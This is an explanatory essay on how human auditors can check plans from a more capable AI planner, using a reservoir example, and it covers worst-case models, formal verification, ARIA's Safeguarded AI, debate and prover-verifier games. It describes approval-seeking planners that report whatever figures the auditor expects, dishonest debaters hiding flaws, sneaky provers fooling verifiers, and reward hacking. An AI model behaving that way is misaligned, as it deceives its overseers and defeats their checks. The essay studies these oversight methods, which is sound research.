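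To keep the error below 5% of the reward a plan can earn, the auditor therefore needs e to be about 0.01 for ten steps, 0.001 for a hundred and 0.0001 for a thousand. If the auditor picks the plan their own model rates highest, that plan can fall short of the best one by twice the limit, because the auditor may overrate the plan they pick and underrate the best one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees have to come from how developers train a simulator, because further mathematical analysis of the gap would improve them little.

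### Planning for the worst model

The reservoir is a short problem with high stakes. A single uncertain step separates the decision from the outcome, but the outcomes range from −100 to +10. Suppose the auditor accepts that their inflow forecast could be off by e, and lets that much probability move from the good outcome of holding the water to the bad one. Holding is then worth at least

(0.95 − e) × 10 + (0.05 + e) × (−100) = 4.5 − 110e.

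The release is worth −5 either way, so it beats the worst case for holding once e exceeds 9.5/110, or about 0.086. At that point the worst-case chance of heavy inflow passes 13.6%, the same break-even point as before. An auditor who wants to be safe against their own mistakes should then prefer releasing. They only have to accept that their own 5% could be more than 8.6 percentage points too low, even if they don't believe the planner's 30%.

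Researchers call a decision problem of this kind a *robust Markov decision process*. The auditor replaces their single model with a set of models, and scores each plan by its value under the least favourable one:

V_worst(π) = the smallest value of V(π) under any model in the set.

In an *interval model*, the set consists of ranges, such as "the chance of heavy inflow is between 3% and 20%". Holding is worth −12 at the top of that range, which is worse than releasing water. For longer plans, the auditor can work backwards from the last step and choose the worst probabilities at each step. This is quick, but it can be too pessimistic. For example, a plan might hold water through one storm and then empty the reservoir before the next, counting on heavy inflow to refill it. The step-by-step calculation uses a higher chance of heavy inflow for the first storm than for the second, even if both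 storms come from the same weather pattern.

The auditor also has to decide which errors to allow for. If they thought the release could also end in −100, its worst case would be −5 − 95e. Holding would then have the better worst case until e passed 0.63, so the calculation would no longer be a reason to release water. The result above depends on the auditor being right that releasing water is safe.

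A related technique is *over-approximation*, which means including more possible behaviours in the model than the world really has. An engineer who doesn't know how quickly the gate crew will respond can require the plan to work for any delay between zero and two hours. If it does, it will work for the real delay. The engineer could also assume that any structure nobody has inspected for ten years may fail under load. That rule would stop the auditor from opening the old spillway, even though they know nothing about its foundations. But every rule of this kind rejects some good plans. This one would also stop the auditor from releasing water through the ordinary outlets if they hadn't been inspected for ten years. The auditor also has to think of the right category, because a rule about uninspected structures won't catch a new one with bad concrete.

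### Where the error figure comes from

An auditor who applies one value of e to all three plans gets these worst cases:

| Allowed error (e) | Hold the water | Release water now | Open the old spillway | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −5 | 8 | Spillway |
| 0.05 | −1 | −5 | 2.6 | Spillway |
| 0.10 | −6.5 | −5 | −2.8 | Spillway |
| 0.15 | −12 | −5 | −8.2 | Release |
| 0.25 | −23 | −5 | −19 | Release |

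Suppose the auditor compares their forecasts with the results of the dam's routine operations and measures an error of 0.1 in total variation distance. For the spillway, they let a tenth of the probability move from +8 to −100 and conclude that opening it is worth at least −2.8. They open it, and the true value is −40. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1 doesn't apply to opening the spillway. The auditor gives no probability to damage to the foundations, which is certain, so the distance for this action is 1.

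Routine operations didn't reveal this because nobody opened the spillway during them. If one operation in a thousand had used it, a complete failure of prediction in that case would have raised the average error by only 0.001. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that limits the average error instead of every error. But that average is over the states the plan would visit, and a plan to open the spillway visits only states where the model is wrong. To limit the plan's average error, the auditor must multiply the average error in the records by the largest ratio between how often the plan visits a state and how often the records do. Here the ratio would be 1,000, or infinite if nobody had ever opened the spillway.

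A planner rewarded for approval makes this worse because its search favours plans that the auditor overrates. The auditor's average error on past plans that were not chosen for being overrated will tend to be lower than its error on the plan the AI proposes.

In the averaged version, the states that count are the ones the plan visits *according to the auditor's model*, so the auditor can work out where to look before anyone acts. At the reservoir, the auditor would see that the plan sends water down the spillway, find no records of that, and know to send an engineer there.

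The auditor can also give each action its own error figure, based on the evidence for that action. Suppose the 5% for heavy inflow came from 2 cases in 40 similar storms. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 17%. At 17%, holding the water is worth −8.7, so an auditor who allowed for the uncertainty in their own data would already prefer the release. They have no data on the spillway, so the interval for its chance of failure runs from 0 to 100%. The worst case for opening it is then −100, and they leave it shut.

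That auditor gets both decisions right without help from the planner. But an auditor who follows this policy will reject every action without a track record, including the good ones. The method is most useful for choosing among familiar actions and least useful when the planner is valuable because it proposes new ones.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes the same trap for a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a shortcut it has rarely used is safe, but the training data don't include the forklifts there. Delgrange observes that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment, and that these assumptions fail once the robot changes its behaviour. The paper proposes continually updating the estimates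 and marking routes like the shortcut as uncertified. It also points to methods for *safe policy improvement*, which keep a set of all the models that fit the data and accept a new plan only if it beats the old one under every model in the set. These methods need a lot of data and have worked mainly on small problems where a program can list every state.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan to use such limits is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to show that the systems are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They don't think testing can show this, because testers can miss a serious flaw and conditions change after the test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards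 within a day of its release. Their model for a better approach is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better structural theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal has three parts. The first is a *world model* in mathematical form. The second, the *safety specification*, states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The third, the *verifier*, proves that the AI, or a particular output of it, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier needs no access to the AI's reasons, so the AI can remain a black box. For plan checking, the planner's honesty therefore no longer matters, provided that all three parts are right.

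Suppose the specification at the reservoir is that the chance of overflow or damage to the dam must stay below 1%. Holding the water fails whether the chance is 5%, as the auditor estimates, or 30%, so the auditor's error about the storm makes no difference. Releasing water passes. But if the verifier uses the auditor's world model, using the spillway also passes, with a valid proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, over-approximating where it can. They rank the ways of building one by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

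| Level | World model | What this could mean at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the AI's training data | A planner trained on past operations |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts inflow and seepage |
| 2 | Causal models from machine learning, tested against human-made ones | Flood models written by an AI, which must give due weight to the published ones |
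| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers check every part of those models |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Equations for water and rock that provably leave nothing out |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Gate software that never orders two gates open at once, whatever its sensors report |

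A specification has an advantage over a score because a plan can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications with an upper limit, to reduce the pressure that pushes a planner's search towards the model's errors. An upper limit would help at the reservoir, because a planner that only has to meet the specification has no reason to prefer the spillway to the release. It wouldn't stop a planner whose own goals favour the spillway.

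They also expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Lobel and Parr use the same quantity, which falls quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. The reply is sound, but ε has to be estimated, and the spillway shows what can happen when the estimate is based on the wrong records.

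They also reply that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean accurate models of the world are possible. That shows such a model can exist, but not that people could read it. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts storm tracks very well, yet it would rank at level 1 because forecasters can't explain it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and readability may trade off, particularly when the model has to predict people. They suggest keeping the model readable by specifying a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In effect, they would give up precision so that experts can audit the model, which again means rejecting more good plans.

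### What a proof leaves out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software had no internal faults of certain kinds. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

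Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless, he argues, would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A critic replied under Dickson's post that nobody had proposed this. The proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce any of a list of known pathogens.

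The critic is right that narrow questions are much easier. For example, hydrologists can model well whether the water will rise above the top of the dam. But someone has to choose the narrow questions, and the reservoir auditor would have no reason to include one about the foundations. Verification is therefore less useful when auditors don't know about a danger, but it is still worth doing for the dangers they do know about.

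Dickson's point about initial conditions applies most directly to the dam. Predicting what a system will do requires knowing its present state as well as the laws that govern it. Engineers understand how water seeps through rock, but the auditor doesn't know the condition of this particular rock. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that, for this reason, even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, and they propose to infer the missing facts from data with suitable caution. Dickson complains that they say no more about this, although collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

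He also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, since the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. A dam's owner likewise can't be sure that the original drawings match the dam. Supporters of verification have a partial answer, which is to design new systems to be easy to verify and inspect. An engineer can do this for a new gate controller, but not for a spillway built decades ago.

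Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more basic criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the three-part proposal moves the problem without solving it, because its supporters must now convince everyone that the world model matches the real world. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He adds that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools.

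His point about size matters less for plan checking, because the auditor can verify the plan and ignore the planner. It would matter if the plan were itself a neural network that operates the gates. Moving the problem can be worthwhile, because several experts can examine a world model months before a storm and then use it to check hundreds of plans, whereas an auditor who examines each plan afresh has a few hours for it. The drawback is that the world model stays the same while planners search for plans that pass, so every planner that finds a flaw in it can exploit that flaw until someone notices.

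### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

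The programme changed direction in November 2025. Dalrymple, who then directed it, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, but he now expected general models to acquire many of those skills. ARIA cancelled the selection and decided to put more into mathematical tools that any AI could use.

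Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million set aside for specialised training will go to the tools instead. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where one candidate is a firewall, with a proof of correctness, that would protect links between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists microelectronics as another probable early focus. The programme ends in late 2027.

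A large part of the plan concerns *certificates*, which make a proof easy to check. For a gate controller, a certificate could be a formula that turns the state of the reservoir into a single number. If the number starts below a limit, and no step the controller takes can raise it above that limit, the reservoir stays safe however long the controller runs. The auditor doesn't have to follow every possible history, and so avoids the simulation lemma's error bound, which grows with each step. An AI can do the hard work of finding the formula, while a small trusted program checks it. The certificate still depends on the model, because it covers only the steps that the model allows.

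Ammann accepts this. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those carefully. She also acknowledges Dickson's point that it is hard to show that a proof applies to the system someone is actually using. She suggests that for climate, epidemics and other subjects with uncertain causes, the tools may have to check whether models are consistent instead of whether they are correct.

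Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with the modelling and specification only once it was superintelligent, if at all. AI's progress in writing software and proofs since then doesn't refute him, because he expected progress on proofs. ARIA says it is starting with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and feedback is faster, and it doesn't say that physical modelling has failed. Still, a world model can come closer to being exact for software than for anything else. Ammann lists water operations among the possible later applications, and a proof about a real reservoir would test the critics' case better than a proof about a firewall.

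### Radiotherapy's second calculation

Hospitals already use a modest version of this approach for plans that few people could judge by eye. In modern radiotherapy, planning software searches for beam shapes and intensities that give a tumour a high dose and the organs around it a low dose. The software predicts the dose with a model of how radiation travels through the body. *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* notes that newer techniques have made plans much more complex, and that hospitals need to check whether the software models their small radiation fields accurately enough. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* describes two checks. Staff can deliver the plan to a detector before the patient arrives, which takes time on the treatment machine, or recalculate the dose with an independent program.

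Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues describe independent calculation as a long-standing "mainstay" of quality assurance in *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*, written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. They also recommend *action levels*, limits on how far the two calculations may differ before someone has to investigate. At a hospital with a 5% level, someone would have to investigate a plan with a calculated tumour dose of 70 units if the second calculation gave less than 66.5 or more than 73.5.

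*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement‐based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, Glenn et al., 2019) compared the two kinds of check against a trustworthy measurement of the dose delivered. IMRT is radiotherapy that varies the intensity of its beams, and QA is quality assurance. Hospitals that want to join clinical trials have to treat a *phantom*, a dummy head and neck with detectors inside, and a national centre checks whether the right dose arrived. The study used 337 of these treatments, 18 of which had failed.

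In figures that Kry presented in 2018, the hospitals' own measurements flagged one of the 18 failures (6%) at common clinical limits, while the recalculation flagged 13 (72%). Across all possible limits, the recalculation scored 0.79 and the measurements 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only 18 failures the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Neither method performed well on modest errors, where the dose was poor but not bad enough to fail.

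The centre ran the second program with generic data for each class of treatment machine, while a hospital adjusts its planning software to its own machines. The second program still caught most of the serious failures. An auditor's model can therefore be useful without being more accurate than the planner's, if it makes different errors and someone investigates large disagreements.

This check also has a different purpose. The reservoir auditor judged which plan was best, whereas a medical physicist judges whether a plan will do what its maker predicts. The planner and the auditor both predict that the release will lose 5 points, so it would pass, and the auditor could approve it if they found that loss acceptable. For the spillway, an honest planner predicts −40 and the auditor predicts 8, so the auditor would stop the plan and send someone to inspect the foundations.

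Radiotherapy has two advantages that the reservoir lacks. Physicists know how radiation deposits its dose, so both programs model the same process and leave little out. The planning software also reports the dose its model implies, because it has not learned to seek approval. A reservoir planner that had learned to do so would report 8 for the spillway, so the two figures would agree exactly and the plan would pass.

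## Can the planner be made to justify its predictions?

A planner that seeks approval can easily report the figures the auditor expects. Reasons for those figures are harder to fake, because the planner has to point to records and physical processes that other people can check or dispute.

To justify an empirical prediction, the planner needs a claim precise enough to turn out wrong, data that support it, and a mechanism that explains why the data should apply to this case. The data and the mechanism depend on smaller claims, which the auditor can question too. An honest planner might justify the reservoir's two disputed predictions like this:

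| | Heavy inflow has a 30% chance | The spillway flow will damage the foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12 of 40 similar storms brought heavy inflow | None, because nobody has opened the spillway for years |
| Mechanism | Rain runs off ground that is already wet | Water gets through a cracked joint and washes out the material below |
| Smaller claims | The 40 storms resemble this one, and the ground is wet now | The joint has cracked, the material is loose, and the flow is fast enough to move it |
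| Possible check | Look up the storms and measure the soil | Inspect the joint and drill a sample |

The storm is the easier case because there are records of past storms. If 12 of 40 similar storms brought heavy inflows, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of one is about 17% to 47%. Releasing the water is better than holding it whenever that chance is above 13.6%, so it is better across the whole interval. But the auditor's 5% could also come from records, say 2 heavy inflows in 40 storms. The planner and the auditor would then disagree about which storms resemble this one, and a planner with an archive of 2,000 storms could find 40 to support almost any figure. The auditor should therefore ask for the planner's rule for choosing storms and apply it to the archive themselves.

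The foundations have no such track record, so the prediction depends on the mechanism and an inspection. Suppose an inspection leaves the auditor 90% sure of each of the three smaller claims, and their doubts about them are independent. The chance of damage is then at least 0.9³, or about 73%. Opening the spillway is worth 8 if the foundations hold and −40 if they don't, so releasing water is better if the chance of damage is above 13/48, or about 27%. The 73% is well above that threshold, so the auditor can act on the argument without being fully convinced by it.

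A proof checker such as Lean can check a mathematical proof without any knowledge of the subject, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It rejects the whole proof if one step doesn't. But no fixed rule can settle whether two storms are alike or whether a photograph shows a crack, so someone has to judge, and that person may know much less than the planner.

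### Two AIs and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping a human judge by setting a second AI against the first. Both AIs see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and developers train both AIs on the verdicts. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because they may give the same answer. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

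Suppose the planner recommends opening the spillway, and a copy of the same AI acts as its critic. Both have read the dam's archive.

1. The planner says that engineers designed the spillway for this much water.
2. The critic replies that the flow will damage the foundations.
3. The planner says that the spillway carried a larger flow in 1998 and did no damage.
4. The critic replies that a joint in the channel floor has cracked since then, and shows an inspection photograph.
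5. The planner says that a contractor sealed the cracks.
6. The critic replies that the contractor sealed only the upper joints, and that the photograph shows the lowest one.

The judge now has to check whether one repair record lists the lowest joint, and doesn't need to understand how water moves through rock. At step 5, the planner could have argued that an open crack is harmless, and would have done so if that had been its best reply. So if both sides argue well, the judge can ignore the arguments that neither side pursued.

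Irving and colleagues compare debate between AIs to the game of Go. A beginner can't evaluate a professional's move, but they can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and see who probably played better. Irving and colleagues also draw an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A fast algorithm that judges a single AI's answers can handle problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. If the algorithm instead judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger.

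One example is counting the prime numbers below a huge number. The first AI gives a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. The opponent picks a false one, and the first AI has to split it again. For a trillion numbers, about 40 rounds leave a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

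Their first experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it recognised the digit 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the six pixels. The judge chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't.

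The programs couldn't lie about the pixels, and debate needs evidence that the debaters can't falsify. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, if the archive had no record of the lowest joint and nobody could reach it before the storm, neither AI could prove its point. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. The critic could then win by showing that nobody can know the joint's condition without an inspection, which might be reason enough to leave the spillway shut.

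The judge's existing beliefs are another obstacle. Both AIs might accept a premise that the judge rejects. The reservoir auditor, for example, starts out certain that the spillway is sound. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and finding out which questions people judge badly.

### Debating the odds of a storm

The halving method also works on a simulation that follows fixed rules. To check a simulated 24-hour flood, the planner gives the water level after 12 hours, the critic says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues explain that this method fails when the steps involve chance.

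A planner that wants to hold the water could present a simulated storm in which each hour's rain falls in the lightest third of its likely range. No single hour would look suspicious, but if the hours are independent, the chance of 24 such hours in a row is about one in 280 billion (3²⁴). The critic could respond with other simulated storms that bring heavy inflow, but a dishonest critic could use the same tactic against a fair sample. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

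Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023) designed debates that can handle chance and that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the AIs have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own calculation is short.

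### A flaw that nobody can find

If the AIs don't write out the whole argument, a dishonest one can hide a flaw in the part that nobody examines. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates between people over physics questions. The judges were chosen because they passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument without already knowing the answer. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

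The debater picks a smaller claim that would support their answer, sounds like something an honest person would say, and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. They defend that claim with another of the same kind, and so on, until they are either defending something true or have made enough false claims to support almost anything. Because the debater doesn't know which claims are false, their opponent doesn't know either.

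Suppose the floor of the spillway consists of 512 concrete slabs, and the planner argues that it is safe because there is solid ground under every one. Seepage readings have convinced both AIs that there is a cavity under one slab, but neither knows which. The planner divides the floor into eight stretches and claims that each is sound, and the critic has to guess which one to challenge. They then narrow that stretch to one of eight groups of slabs, and that group to one of eight slabs, in the same way. An engineer who drills under the final slab will find the cavity in one of every 512 debates on average. Drilling under 20 slabs at random would find it about 4% of the time.

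A true argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden flaw. Even if all 512 slabs were sound, a dishonest critic could insist that there was a cavity somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell the two situations apart. If there were a cavity, an honest critic could cite the seepage readings, but it might be unable to explain to a layperson why they point to one.

There seem to be broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. But experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. If the planner gives heavy inflow a 30% chance because of a pattern it learned from thousands of storms, there may be no such argument for the planner and critic to examine.

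### Scoring the doubt

*Prover-estimator debate* is meant to remove the need to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two AIs different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and breaks its answer into smaller claims. The *estimator* only has to give each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim, bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. A human judge settles the last claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

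In the spillway example, the planner is the prover. The estimator says that the floor almost certainly has a cavity, that it is equally likely to be under any slab, and that each stretch therefore has a 7/8 chance of being sound. After two more rounds, it gives the last slab a 511/512 chance. Suppose the planner bets that this is too low, and the engineer drills:

- If the ground is solid, which happens 511 times in 512, the planner gains 1/512.
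- If there is a cavity, the planner loses 511/512.

On average the planner gains nothing, because the estimator has stated its doubt accurately. The planner also receives a starting reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first estimate. The estimator thinks a cavity is almost certain, so a planner that calls the spillway safe will almost never receive this reward. The planner therefore does better in training by admitting that the spillway is unsafe. It can also win points by predicting when the estimator's figure for a claim won't fit its figures for the claim's parts, so the estimator can't call the whole argument doubtful and every part of it certain.

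Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, compete with the prover in this way using not much more computation than the prover does. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the prover can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

An honest prover can win only if two assumptions hold. The AI must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Even if up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be badly flawed, the majority still holds. A claim that all 512 slabs are sound isn't stable, because a single cavity would make it false.

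With an unstable argument like that, the method saves little work compared with checking every slab. Even if the spillway were sound, the planner would need a more stable argument, such as the results of a test flow with gauges under the whole channel. If it had none, the method would tend to reject its claim even though the claim was true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because the method can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind.

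Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their main theorem in a later revision because an early version of the paper defined stability wrongly. The guarantee concerns training over many questions, and it doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate. It assumes that training settles where the theory predicts and that the human judge's final answers are correct. They list systematic human mistakes among the problems still to solve.

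They also suggest that AIs could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on evidence. At the reservoir, a program could verify the arithmetic of a flood forecast, and the AIs could debate claims about the slabs.

### Writing for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker model can check. Anil and colleagues proposed such a *prover-verifier game* in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version with grade-school mathematics problems in 2024. Kirchner's team trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts. They repeated the cycle so that the verifier learned from the sneaky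 prover's wrong solutions.

The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check solutions also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, which training had made more convincing. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, which is a reason to train for clarity as well.

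Developers train a verifier on problems whose answers they know. They could train one on past dam operations, but it might miss a danger that never arose during those operations, such as damage to the foundations. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined has the same weakness.

### Experiments with judges who know less

Most early debate experiments created a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the first results conflicted. Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a story. Michael and colleagues then found that debates did help when the judge couldn't see the story at all, could question the debaters and could decide when to end the debate.

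Khan and colleagues ran the best-known debate experiment in 2024. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

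In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. One baseline was *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge questions it. Debate did better than consultancy, but where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, it didn't consistently beat judges who answered on their own.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The reservoir auditor is in that position unless someone provides a critic. In human consultancies, judges made many of their errors because consultants obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

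The spillway debate resembles the hidden-text experiments because the critic can quote a repair record that the judge hasn't read. Debating a forecast based on a pattern in thousands of storms is more like the tasks where debate gave no reliable advantage.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who start out with a false belief, as the reservoir auditor does. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three short turns each, and a judge who guessed would be right half the time. They balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. They recruited 507 people across the human experiments and also used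 weaker AI models as judges.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |

Unlike consultancy, debate helped people significantly, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges in the same pool. An auditor could therefore act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest, though this would leave many plans undecided.

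The AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Sonnet 4 got worse, though its decline after debate could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy slightly, from 13.1% to 8.1%. An AI judge that shared the auditor's mistaken belief about the spillway might be no easier to correct than the auditor.

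*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate helps a weak AI judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. A single critique provides most of the benefit, so an auditor short of time could ask a second AI for its best objection to the plan and then verify that objection.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs cooperate to resolve their disagreements step by step instead of debating. With one pair of AIs, this made the weakest judges 6.3% more accurate on average than debate did, but it did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. The weakest judges may find it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between two skilled opponents. But an auditor who relies on the AIs to agree no longer has a critic with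 a reason to object.

Debate can also serve as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares it with ordinary training on another AI's judgments. The model trained through debate did less *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly), but its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on verified answers. In preliminary tests, the critic learned to win by writing long answers, because the judge favoured them. Learning to convince the judge of a correct solution was also harder for the critic than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

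These experiments used questions about stories, scientific facts, mathematics and code, where researchers already knew the right answer. They give no direct evidence about debates over what would happen if someone opened a spillway. The closest parallel is judges' false beliefs about an unfamiliar technology, and debate corrected only some of those.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

The judge's task becomes harder if false arguments persuade as well as true ones. In some experiments, Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. In groups of seven copies of the same model, judges whose right answer was in the minority gave it up 16.5% of the time, while judges whose wrong answer was in the minority switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In groups that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion made the mixed groups of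 seven more accurate and the identical groups slightly less accurate.

Copies of one model may also miss the same things. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems that do safety research to make errors that are more alike than people's, because the systems share weights, training data and training methods. Some of the errors may look nothing like human mistakes. Training on human approval also leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, as it did for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Bowkis and colleagues write about whether an AI is safe to deploy, but their argument applies equally to AI systems that check a plan.

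Suppose an AI reviewer misses a dangerous flaw one time in five. If three reviewers' errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if in 15% of cases the flaw falls in a gap that all three inherited from the same training data, they will all miss it at least 15% of the time. Adding a hundred more reviewers of the same kind won't lower that minimum.

Irving and colleagues want the opponents in a debate to be equally strong, because a stronger AI could tell lies that its rival can't refute. The easiest way to ensure this is to use the same AI on both sides. At the reservoir, a copy of the planner used as critic would know everything the planner knows about the foundations, but it would also share any mistake in the planner's model. A different AI might catch that mistake, as a second dose program does in radiotherapy, but it might know less about dams and lose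 the argument. An auditor could use both, with a copy to expose what the planner knows and a different AI to look for its mistakes.

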